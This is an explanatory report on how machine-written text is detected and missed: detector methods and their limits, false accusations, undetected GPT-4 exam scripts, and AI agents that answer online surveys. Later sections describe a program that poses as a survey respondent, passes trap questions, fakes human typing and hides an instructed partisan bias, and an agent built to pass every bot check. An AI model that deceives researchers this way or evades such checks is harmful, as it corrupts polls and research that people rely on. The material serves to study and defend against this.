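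The researchers also made recordings in which speech software read out scripts, some adapted from real human conversations. These recordings help to separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. Listeners identified them as artificial 64% of the time, so a synthetic voice could reveal that a recording was artificial even when people had largely written the script.

The voice can't explain all of the difference from typed tests. Listeners judged one short recording at a time and couldn't ask questions, and the systems had much simpler instructions than the San Diego persona prompt. Some of the systems' faults would be visible in writing too. For example, when one speaker mentioned a plan to spend five days in Korea, a system called it an absolutely amazing choice.

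General-purpose AI models judged the recordings with an average accuracy of 45%, compared with 73% for people. Li and colleagues then trained a model for the task, and it reached 96%. As with the written answers, the recordings contained more clues than most judges used.

Later speech systems still sound less human than people do. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) compared synthetic voices with actors playing the same role. On average, listeners chose the synthetic voice as more human-like only 19% of the time. When asked which voice they preferred in the conversation, they chose the synthetic one 36% of the time on average, and they preferred one of the systems about as often as the actor.

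## Detection software: how it scores a text and whom it wrongly accuses

GPTZero, which picked out most of the machines in the San Diego transcripts, is one of several detectors that universities and publishers use to check who wrote a text. A detector gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more false negatives.

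### Probability scores

A detector can measure how predictable a text is by running it through a language model and noting the probability the model assigns to each token. People choose unlikely tokens more often than language models, which mostly pick likely ones.

The detector then averages −log P over the whole text, where P is the probability of each token given all the earlier ones. Raising e to the power of this average gives the text's perplexity. A text with a perplexity of 20 is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens.

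Low perplexity is weak evidence by itself, because a person who writes about a familiar subject in standard phrases also produces predictable text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compare each text with slightly altered copies of itself:

1. A program hides random pairs of neighbouring words until it has hidden 15% of the text. A second language model fills the gaps with plausible words. The program repeats this to make 100 altered copies.
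2. The model suspected of writing the text computes the log probability of the original and of each copy.
3. The program subtracts the copies' average from the original's value:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

where x is the original, x̃ stands for the copies and p is the probability under the suspected model.

4. It divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' values and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

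The method works because a model's own text tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely. A person's text usually doesn't, so a change can make it either more or less likely.

Suppose an article has a log probability of −300, and its copies average −320 with a standard deviation of 8. Then d is 20 and the final score is 2.5, which suggests that the model wrote the article. For a journalist's article, the figures might be −400, −402 and 8, giving a score of only 0.25. The journalist's text is much less probable overall, but DetectGPT measures only how far the probability falls when the words change.

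Researchers often report a detector's performance as its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, while the best earlier method that scored texts by their probability reached 0.81.

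DetectGPT works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and ChatGPT did not provide them. It also has to score about a hundred altered copies of every text, although *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) describes a quicker version.

### Classifiers trained on examples

The leading commercial detectors learn from labelled examples instead. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company of that name builds its detector. The company's collection includes about 16 million news texts, 8 million web articles and 234,000 essays, some by people and some by language models. The company removes accidental differences, such as formatting, that would let the program tell human from machine texts without learning anything about the writing. Training then adjusts a neural network's parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

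GPTZero classifies a text as human, AI or mixed. With only two classes, a score of 50% could mean that the detector identified half the text as machine-written with high confidence, or that it could not determine who wrote any of it. The program also scores each sentence separately.

A classifier can fail badly on kinds of writing that were missing from its training examples. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on Czech news, magazines and books, along with imitations by GPT-4o. It correctly classified 99% of new texts of the same kinds. But when they gave it summaries of university theses from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it flagged 80% of them as machine-written.

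New language models cause a similar problem, so detector makers have to keep collecting text and retraining their software. Adam and colleagues also use complaints from users who dispute a verdict to decide which examples to collect next.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's maker builds into its output. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular scheme. Before the model picks each token, a random-number generator uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but a program that can recreate the lists can count the green tokens.

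If the two lists are always the same size, a person writing a text of 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts.

Watermarks help honest writers because the lists keep changing, so a formal style or a small vocabulary should hardly affect the count. A watermark's maker can also calculate the false positive rate in advance, whereas a classifier's maker has to estimate it from samples of human writing.

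Sadasivan and colleagues report that a watermark detector caught 99.8% of machine texts with 1% false positives in a test against human news articles. Watermarking only works if all the major model makers take part, since a student could otherwise use a model without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues also found that someone who queries a watermarked model often enough can learn the watermark's pattern and write text that the detector attributes to the model.

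A maker could instead store everything its model writes and let examiners search the collection for similar passages. This also requires the maker's cooperation, and it would mean keeping users' private conversations.

### Whether detection has a theoretical limit

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection without a watermark will become harder as models improve. They measure the difference between human and machine text by total variation distance (TV). Any set of texts contains some share of all machine texts and some share of all human texts, and TV is the largest difference between those two shares for any set. If one set contains 60% of machine texts and 50% of human texts, and no other set has a larger gap, TV is 0.1. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

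A detector's flagged texts are also a set, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV:

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second as the threshold changes. Using the highest true-positive rate that the inequality allows at every point gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

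For TV = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. Even the best possible detector would then rank a machine text above a human one at most 59.5% of the time. If it wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 11% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The inequality is a theorem, but the prediction about the future depends on the assumption that better models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data and in four sizes of GPT-2, an old model, after reducing its vocabulary to five groups of tokens. This is weak evidence about today's models. Mitchell and colleagues doubt the assumption because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models they could test. They add that developers train models on people's feedback, which may make the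 models' writing less like ordinary human text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but reply that a detector can usually look at more than one sample. Many sentences from the same source may provide strong evidence even when a single sentence provides little. They prove that TV for a collection of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, unless human and machine text are exactly the same.

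Suppose 55% of a machine's sentences and 45% of a person's have some feature, such as a list of three items, and the sentences don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance for one sentence is 0.1, and a detector that checks one sentence for the feature has an AUROC of 0.55. If it counts the feature across 100 independent sentences, its AUROC rises to about 0.92, and with 400 it is above 0.99. Weak signs also add up for a judge who asks many questions in a Turing test.

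In one experiment with real text, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two samples from the same source instead of one. Several existing detectors also did better on longer passages.

The two results are compatible because TV depends on how much text the detector receives. Chakraborty's result describes the best possible detector, which would use the exact probabilities of a person and of a machine producing any given text. No real detector has these probabilities. The simplest form of the result also assumes that the samples are independent, but sentences in an essay share a subject and a style. A second theorem allows for such dependence and requires more samples.

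The reply therefore applies best to an account that has posted thousands of messages, whereas a teacher has one essay of a fixed length. Earlier essays might provide more text, but a student who used a machine this time may have written those without help.

### How accurate current detectors are

In early 2023 OpenAI released a classifier trained on text from 34 language models, but withdrew it later that year. Detectors have become much better since then, at least on complete, unedited texts.

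In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an older free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on a matching set from each of four language models. The human passages included news, blogs, reviews, novels and CVs.

For each category of text, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated human and machine passages. At those thresholds, Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every category and missed at most 2% of machine passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 2.4% and missed at most 7%. The free detector, which OpenAI trained to recognise GPT-2, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages.

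These figures show the detectors at their best, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds using the same passages they tested. An examiner who doesn't know which texts are machine-written can't do this. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with at most about 4% in any category with the tuned thresholds. Pangram still did well, with no false positives in 1,992 passages. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.15%, so Pangram may still accuse some people wrongly.

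The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and all predated 2022. Three newer models wrote the machine passages, either from a short, plain request or in imitation of one of these authors.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain machine passages missed | Imitations missed |
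|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. All three detectors did worst on imitations of scientific writing, missing between 24% and 29% of them.

The gap between a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates can't exceed TV, so Pangram's perfect score on plain passages suggests that TV was close to 1 for texts of this kind and length. The theoretical limit therefore hardly restricted the detectors, even though the models were far more capable than GPT-2. But Pangram caught only 75% of the scientific imitations. This fits Sadasivan's broader point that detection gets harder when a model copies particular people closely, although a better detector might have caught more.

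GPTZero's own test gave results similar to Epoch AI's for GPTZero but worse for its competitor Pangram. Adam and colleagues report that GPTZero caught more than 97% of machine texts in each of five categories, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the same test, Pangram caught only 87% of scientific abstracts. Epoch AI found that Pangram caught every plain scientific passage, but Epoch AI used different texts and a newer version of Pangram. Adam and colleagues warn that companies can cherry-pick test data, and that results on familiar kinds of text are too optimistic.

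Their comparison also shows how quickly older methods become outdated. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, Fast-DetectGPT caught 33% of the essays by recent models and almost none of the product reviews. It has to estimate the probabilities with an older, freely available model, which is a poor substitute for the ones that wrote the texts.

Both independent tests used human passages written before ChatGPT's release, which is the easiest way to be sure that people wrote them. But people who read chatbot prose every day may have started to write more like it. If so, the tests underestimate how often detectors now flag honest writers.

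### Short, edited and mixed texts

Detectors are less reliable on short texts, which contain fewer clues. Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages of fewer than 50 words, about the length of the longest message in the San Diego games. GPTZero missed up to 13% of machine-written Amazon reviews of this length, and Pangram missed up to 1.5%. Both wrongly flagged about 2% to 3% of the human-written reviews of products and restaurants. Originality.ai did not score some of the passages because they were too short.

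Rewriting a machine's text generally lowers the chance that a detector will catch it.

A more common difficulty is that many texts have both a human and a machine author. A student may write an essay and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar, or write half of it and let the chatbot finish. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) turns human texts into machine texts step by step. When Claude Haiku, a small general-purpose model, acted as the detector, it correctly classified 92% of the original news articles but only 78% after the first step. It correctly classified only 53% of scientific abstracts even before any machine had changed them.

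Adam and colleagues try to solve this with a separate label, "polished", for human texts that a model has improved. Their detector gave this label to 4,175 of 4,631 such texts, or 90%. It labelled 247 of the others as AI and 205 as human. The company's polished examples exclude texts that the model changed very little or very much, so a real mixture of essays may be harder to sort.

GPTZero treats "polished" text as a kind of AI text, although a person wrote the original. Whether the student has done anything wrong depends on the rules. Berkeley Law's policy of May 2026, which Authors Alliance's *Proving Humanity* (2026) describes as one of the strictest, forbids AI in every part of coursework except finding sources, so even using a chatbot to correct grammar would be an offence. Many teachers would object far less to a corrected essay than to one that a machine wrote from scratch, but a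 detector with only two labels can't distinguish the two.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that a school first decide what share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly, then set the threshold to stay below that limit. With a lower limit, the detector is less likely to flag essays with light corrections, but it will miss more machine essays. In their test, Pangram met a limit of 0.5% and still caught nearly all machine passages. They also tried a limit of 0.01%, but their sample of 1,992 passages was too small to check it, since 0.01% of 1,992 is only a fifth of a passage.

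### Non-native writers

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. The best-known evidence is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

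Liang and colleagues blamed the writers' limited vocabulary, which makes a text more predictable. To test this, they told ChatGPT to rewrite the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's vocabulary, and the average false-positive rate fell to 12%. When they told it to simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

ChatGPT had helped to write both sets of altered essays, so a detector that flagged a simplified American essay was partly right. This makes the second result hard to interpret. In the first result, the detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had revised them, so a student could have reduced the risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT.

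The study is small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2. The two groups differed in age and assigned task as well as native language. Still, the difference in predictability is real. Al Ali and colleagues measured the same essays with a newer model and found averages that correspond to a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

In Czech, by contrast, Al Ali and colleagues found that essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native schoolchildren, because grammatical mistakes make a text harder to predict. Czech words have many endings, which give learners more chances to make mistakes. The researchers tested three kinds of detector and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. They also found that current detectors can work well without relying on perplexity.

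This doesn't show that the problem has disappeared in English. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, responded to Liang's findings with its own figures. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the company found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI compared the two groups. It is also unclear how much GPTZero depends on perplexity. Epoch AI writes that GPTZero relies on perplexity, while Adam and colleagues describe a trained classifier.

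The largest test of style is *Style as a Confound* (2026), which compares 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editors corrected their English. The author and content stayed the same, so any change in the score had to come from the wording. Some detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores and others gave them higher ones, and the change was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. Detectors therefore don't always put people with less polished English at a disadvantage.

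Autistic writers may face a similar problem, since some report that people and detectors have mistaken their writing for a machine's. The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal.

### How many flagged writers are innocent

The share of flagged writers who are innocent depends on how common machine-written texts are, as with the helpline callers who failed a trick question.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If machines wrote 10% of the essays, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 machine essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. The innocent share of those flagged is

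90 / (900 + 90) ≈ 9%.

If machines wrote only 2%, the detector flags 180 machine essays and 98 human ones, and 35% of the flagged essays are innocent.

| Share of essays written by machines | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |

The number of innocent students flagged changes much less than their share of all flagged students. Even if machines wrote half the essays, the university would still have to deal with 50 false alarms. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the false alarms in the first case to about ten, or 5% of the flagged essays. At the 61% rate that Liang and colleagues found for TOEFL essays in 2023, the detector would flag 5,490 human essays in the second case, and 86% of the flagged essays would be human-written.

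Nobody knows what share of essays is machine-written. Authors Alliance cites College Board research in which American college teachers estimated that nearly three quarters of students use AI to write papers or essays. But a student who uses AI for one paper may write the others alone, and teachers can't see everything their students do.

The risk also grows with the number of essays a student submits. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays at random, an honest student who submits 40 has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. In reality the errors depend on writing style, so a student whose style resembles a machine's may get several false alarms while most others get none. A teacher could easily mistake the repetition for proof.

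For the same reason, a second detector is not an independent check on the first. In Liang's experiment, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, 20% of those tested. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3%.

### Accusations and their outcomes

Plagiarism software can show the source a student copied from, so the student and the examiner can compare the two texts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that a detector can't offer this kind of evidence. GPTZero highlights the sentences that most affected its score, but the highlighting doesn't show who wrote them.

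Some accusations have relied on even less evidence. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a May 2023 news report about a professor who froze students' grades after ChatGPT generated replies saying it had written their papers. ChatGPT was not built as a detector and had no record of the text it had generated for other people. The university, Texas A&M University–Commerce, later said it had cleared several students and that one had admitted using ChatGPT.

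In a more recent dispute with no clear outcome, Pangram flagged a story that the magazine *Granta* had published and that had won recognition in a literary prize run by the Commonwealth Foundation. According to the Authors Guild, both organisations stood by the story and said that detectors are imperfect, but the foundation is reviewing how it selects stories. Pangram's low error rate in tests is a reason to take its result seriously, but it doesn't prove who wrote this story.

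The Authors Guild warns that a writer can lose a contract and their reputation because of a false positive. Some writers say they have already changed their style to avoid sounding like AI.

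## Machine text that nobody noticed: university exams and online surveys

People who mark exams or analyse surveys usually read the answers without considering whether a machine wrote them, unlike a judge in a Turing test or a teacher who runs an essay through a detector. In 2023 researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted machine-written scripts in real exams, and the markers reported only 6% of them. In 2025 a political scientist described a program that completes whole online surveys as an invented person.

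### Invented students at Reading

For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024), a university's technical staff set up accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students. The researchers used these accounts to submit 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to five undergraduate modules, which also received 1,134 scripts from real students. Students took the exams at home and were allowed to use books and the internet, but not AI. Three modules required four short answers within two and a half hours, and two required a 1,500-word essay within eight hours.

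The researchers made little effort to disguise the text. Each prompt was a single sentence that gave the question, a word count and an instruction to refer to academic literature. They removed any reference list that GPT-4 added and made minor changes to the formatting, but did not otherwise edit the essays.

The markers flagged four of the 63 scripts for possible misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. On average, GPT-4's marks were slightly more than five percentage points higher than the students', or just over half a degree class. Only 16% of student scripts scored above GPT-4's median mark for the same module. GPT-4 did worse than most students in the one final-year module, but that result is based on three essays.

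The markers had standard guidance to look for answers that seemed too good for a timed exam, material from outside the course, and references that did not support the claims. Nearly all of them knew that students might use AI, and some had pasted suspicious answers into detectors. However, they did not know that anyone had planted machine-written scripts.

The figure of 94% undetected has several limitations. It counts markers as fooled if they suspected a script but didn't report it, and *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that academics may not report suspicions because they can't easily verify them. Scarfe and colleagues also don't say what share of real scripts the markers flagged. The markers had some ability to pick out the machine's work only if that share was lower than the 6% of machine scripts they flagged. Some of the real students probably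 used AI too, so GPT-4's marks are compared with those for an unknown mixture of human and AI work. And with only 63 scripts, the true rate of flagging could be from about 2% to 15%.

### Take-home exams since then

Ding, Soldà and colleagues ran a similar test in an algorithms course at ETH Zurich (*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, 2025). They added solutions by two OpenAI models to two take-home exams, which had 134 and 122 student submissions. The graders did not know about the experiment. GPT-4o scored below the pass mark, while the newer o1-preview exceeded it.

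Before submitting the solutions, Ding and colleagues removed surplus headings, bullet points and repeated questions, because they found the raw versions easy to tell from students' work. At Reading nobody edited the text this way, and the markers still reported hardly any of it. The subjects were different, and the Zurich researchers, unlike the Reading markers, knew which solutions came from a machine when they noticed the signs.

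A dispute began at Brown University in 2026 after 86 students averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm set by the economist Roberto Serrano. Earlier midterms, which Serrano considered easier, had averaged 65 to 80. Many papers proved one result by the same roundabout argument, which ChatGPT also produced. Serrano then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The other 59 averaged 48.8, down from 95.7 on the midterm. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

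Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, looked at whether nerves, a harder paper or less time could explain the fall in scores. If so, students who did better on the midterm should still have tended to do better on the final, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The actual correlation was 0.06. Machine-written midterm answers would explain such a low correlation, but so would a final that tested largely different material. The scores can't show which of these happened or identify anyone who cheated.

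Some universities have changed their exams without waiting for better evidence. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton scheduled 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later, a fall of 71%. According to the University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test*, the university had issued updated advice to staff and students by the time it announced the results.

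### Why an unwarned reader misses more

When readers don't suspect that a machine wrote a text, they judge it by its quality, and machine text often does well. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) gave 42 students 20 short texts of the kind that survey participants write to justify an answer. People had written ten of them, and ChatGPT had written the other ten, which a second program had reworded to evade detectors.

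The students first rated the quality of each text without knowing that a machine had written any of them. Their ratings showed no clear difference in six of the ten matched pairs, favored the machine's text in three, and favored the person's in one. The researchers then told them that an AI might have written each text and asked them to judge whether it had. The students were right 76% of the time, catching 73% of the machine texts and wrongly flagging 21% of the human ones. Rereading the texts may have helped, but the wording had not changed, so many of the clues must have been there during the first reading.

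A marker who does suspect something also has to decide whether to accuse a student. Readers with the same error rates as these 42 would have caught about 46 of Reading's 63 machine scripts, but they would also have reported about 235 of the 1,134 real ones. To avoid that, a marker has to demand stronger evidence and so will miss more machines. The size of this effect follows from d′, the measure of how well judges tell two things apart. For Lebrun's readers it was about 1.43. If a reader with the same d′ wrongly flags only one person in 1,000, the share H of machine texts caught is given by

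z(H) = d′ + z(0.001) = 1.43 − 3.09 = −1.66,

which makes H about 5%. That is close to Reading's 6%. The texts were different and nobody knows the markers' false-positive rate, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, markers could have been as perceptive as Lebrun's readers and reported almost nothing.

Jones and Bergen's judges in San Diego had no reason for such caution, because they knew that exactly one of their two witnesses was a machine. A marker doesn't know whether machines wrote none of the scripts or half of them, and the rarer machine-written scripts are, the larger the share of accused students who will be innocent.

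The San Diego judges could also compare each witness with another. Markers read many scripts, but none is guaranteed to have been written by a person. They can notice repetition, as Serrano did with the roundabout proof. Scarfe and colleagues kept their scripts to about 5% of the total partly because they worried that many similar answers would stand out.

Finally, a judge who gets an odd reply can ask about it. An exam marker who sees a strange article cited can't ask the student what it says without stepping outside the normal marking process, and survey researchers often can't follow up because they don't know who the respondent was.

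### A program that answers surveys

Many researchers and pollsters recruit people through online panels, whose members answer surveys for small payments. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that could pose as a panel member. One part of the program reads each page and enters the answers, pausing as if to read, moving the mouse realistically, and making and correcting typing errors. The other part passes each question to a language model, which was OpenAI's o4-mini in most tests.

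The model also receives a prompt of about 500 words, a character and a record of its earlier answers. The character has an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party, drawn at random to reflect the American population. The character and the record keep the answers consistent. One 88-year-old character reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports, because the children had grown up. Characters with higher incomes paid more rent, and those with the least education misspelt words more than three times as often as college graduates.

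Each character was believable, but as a group they followed stereotypes too closely. None of those under 30 owned a home, for example. A researcher might notice this in a large sample of such respondents, but not in one questionnaire.

Surveys often include trap questions meant to expose careless people and bots. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed these questions to catch inattentive people, whereas language models are good at following instructions. Westwood had the program answer 20 of them while playing each of 300 characters. Eight tested whether the respondent followed an instruction, nine tested reading comprehension, two asked for a promise to pay attention, and one was a logic problem. The program made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

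The program also never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi. It typed 17 every time.

Other traps are tasks that a model can do but hardly any person can, which survey researchers call "reverse shibboleths". They work like FLAIR's questions about obscure facts. Westwood's examples included writing FORTRAN code, quoting the US Constitution exactly and solving a calculus problem. The program declined 97.7% of these tasks, usually with some version of "I don't know". This is weaker evidence than the 99.8% on ordinary trap questions, because Westwood had refined the prompt on questions like these, while the ordinary ones were new to the program.

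The program imitated human respondents less closely on easier knowledge questions. When asked for the capitals of the US states, it got 75% right overall, and 95.5% when playing someone with a postgraduate degree. Westwood considers the overall score unrealistically high for ordinary respondents.

To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without running them through the survey website, though the paper includes an example of the full process. The experiment therefore shows that a model can give acceptable answers to the questions, but not how often a panel company would notice an account submitting them.

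### Ten to 52 false answers

A small number of such respondents could change the result of a close poll. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 supporters, so 17 extra answers for the rival would reverse the order. Westwood applied this kind of calculation to seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

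With a short added instruction to favour the Republicans, 97% of the program's characters chose the Republican candidate for 2028, compared with 38% without it. The instruction also required the program to keep reporting its characters' original party membership, so pollsters could not have spotted the change by counting Democrats and Republicans.

The evidence comes from a calculation and a laboratory test, and nobody tampered with a real poll. An attacker would also need accounts on the right panel, and the pollster would have to select those accounts. Westwood thinks polls that choose people by random phone number or address are probably immune.

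The program could also mislead researchers without being told to. In a repeat of an experiment on military strikes, it usually identified what the researchers expected to find. Support for a strike in its answers was 57% when the target was not a democracy and 23% when it was. In an earlier version with human participants, the figures were 50% and 41%. A few dozen machine respondents could make a weak effect look much stronger.

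### How common such respondents are

Survey researchers objected that completing a survey is much easier for a program than remaining on a panel undetected. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with an answer, programs that complete a survey when somebody gives them the link, and programs that maintain a panel account on their own. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. Companies such as Prolific track members' devices and behaviour over many surveys, so a false account would need a believable history.

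That objection is fair, but their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is less so. Westwood's paper says that the code for generating and analysing the answers is public, and that only the scripts for entering them into the survey website are withheld. One of the five critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), a response from Verasight, another panel company, accepted that the danger was real but presented it as solvable.

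Surveys that anyone can join through a public link have less protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian survey on foot care that expected about 60 responses. It received 32 in the first three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. The sudden jump revealed the fraud, so an attacker who sent only 30 false responses might have escaped notice.

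In a 2026 measurement of commercial panels, Prolific's researchers used the company's own detection tool on about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1%. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), they flagged about 16% of 400 responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned bots rather than language models. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its tool.

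The second comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by the university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026). They first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents (programs that can operate a website by themselves). They kept the five tests that caught many agents and hardly any people. These were typing records, Google's reCAPTCHA, a reverse shibboleth in several parts, and two traps that used invisible text. An agent reads this text and may obey its instruction to give an unlikely answer. More than 16% of the in-person respondents failed some of the rejected tests, so a researcher who relied on those would have thrown out many honest respondents.

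| Source of responses | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with a simple prompt | 100% | 100% |

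These failure rates include some people. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the share of agents is

(share that failed − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024).

This gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk. Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person, so its true share could be close to zero. These estimates would be too high if people at home paste text or look things up more often than people in a laboratory, and too low if some agents passed all five tests.

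Prolific's study found a much lower figure for MTurk, perhaps partly because it chose only participants with high approval ratings from earlier work. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Many more people probably use a chatbot for part of a survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a small trial in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that they used AI, but in another Prolific sample from 2024, cited by Westwood, 34% said they had used AI to answer such questions.

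### Checks that don't depend on the text

Examiners and researchers can check how somebody produced a text instead of judging its words. Supervision is the most direct way. Dendir and Maxwell compared 648 students in two online courses in 2020. According to Topaz and Bahl's summary, average scores under webcam supervision were 10 to 20 points lower than in earlier, unsupervised classes. Dendir and Maxwell thought the cameras had deterred cheating, although being filmed may also make students nervous.

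A university that brings exams back on campus needs rooms and staff to supervise them. Scarfe and colleagues add that home exams are easier for students with mental health conditions or responsibilities outside their studies, and that supervising exams doesn't prevent students from submitting machine-written coursework. For surveys, software could lock the respondent's screen, but this is impractical on phones, which many people use to answer.

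An oral examination restores the examiner's chance to ask follow-up questions. The 33 students invented for the Reading experiment could not have attended one. Neither the Reading nor the Zurich experiment tested oral examinations, so the case for them here rests on reasoning. A student who had studied a machine's answer carefully might defend it well, but would at least have learnt something. The main drawback is the time required. Ten minutes for each of Reading's 1,134 real scripts would have taken 189 hours, before any marking.

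Typing records were the best single test in Zhang and colleagues' study. The software looked for unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes and suspicious pasting. It flagged none of the 211 people tested in person, though its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.7%, and it caught every commercial agent that worked alone. When a person helped one of the agents, ChatGPT Atlas, the software missed 37% of the responses. It may also miss people who type out a chatbot's answer by hand. Respondents also have to accept that software is recording how they type.

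An agent can type like a person if its maker knows what the software looks for. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew their tests in full to build one, and the finished version passed every test it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, while people took about eight, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find the protection these limits offer "not very reassuring", because AI agents are getting cheaper and their makers can use every published test to learn what to hide. The cost also wouldn't stop someone who wants to influence a poll rather than earn money. At $6.23 each, the 52 answers in Westwood's calculation would cost $324, plus whatever the attacker spent on getting the accounts.

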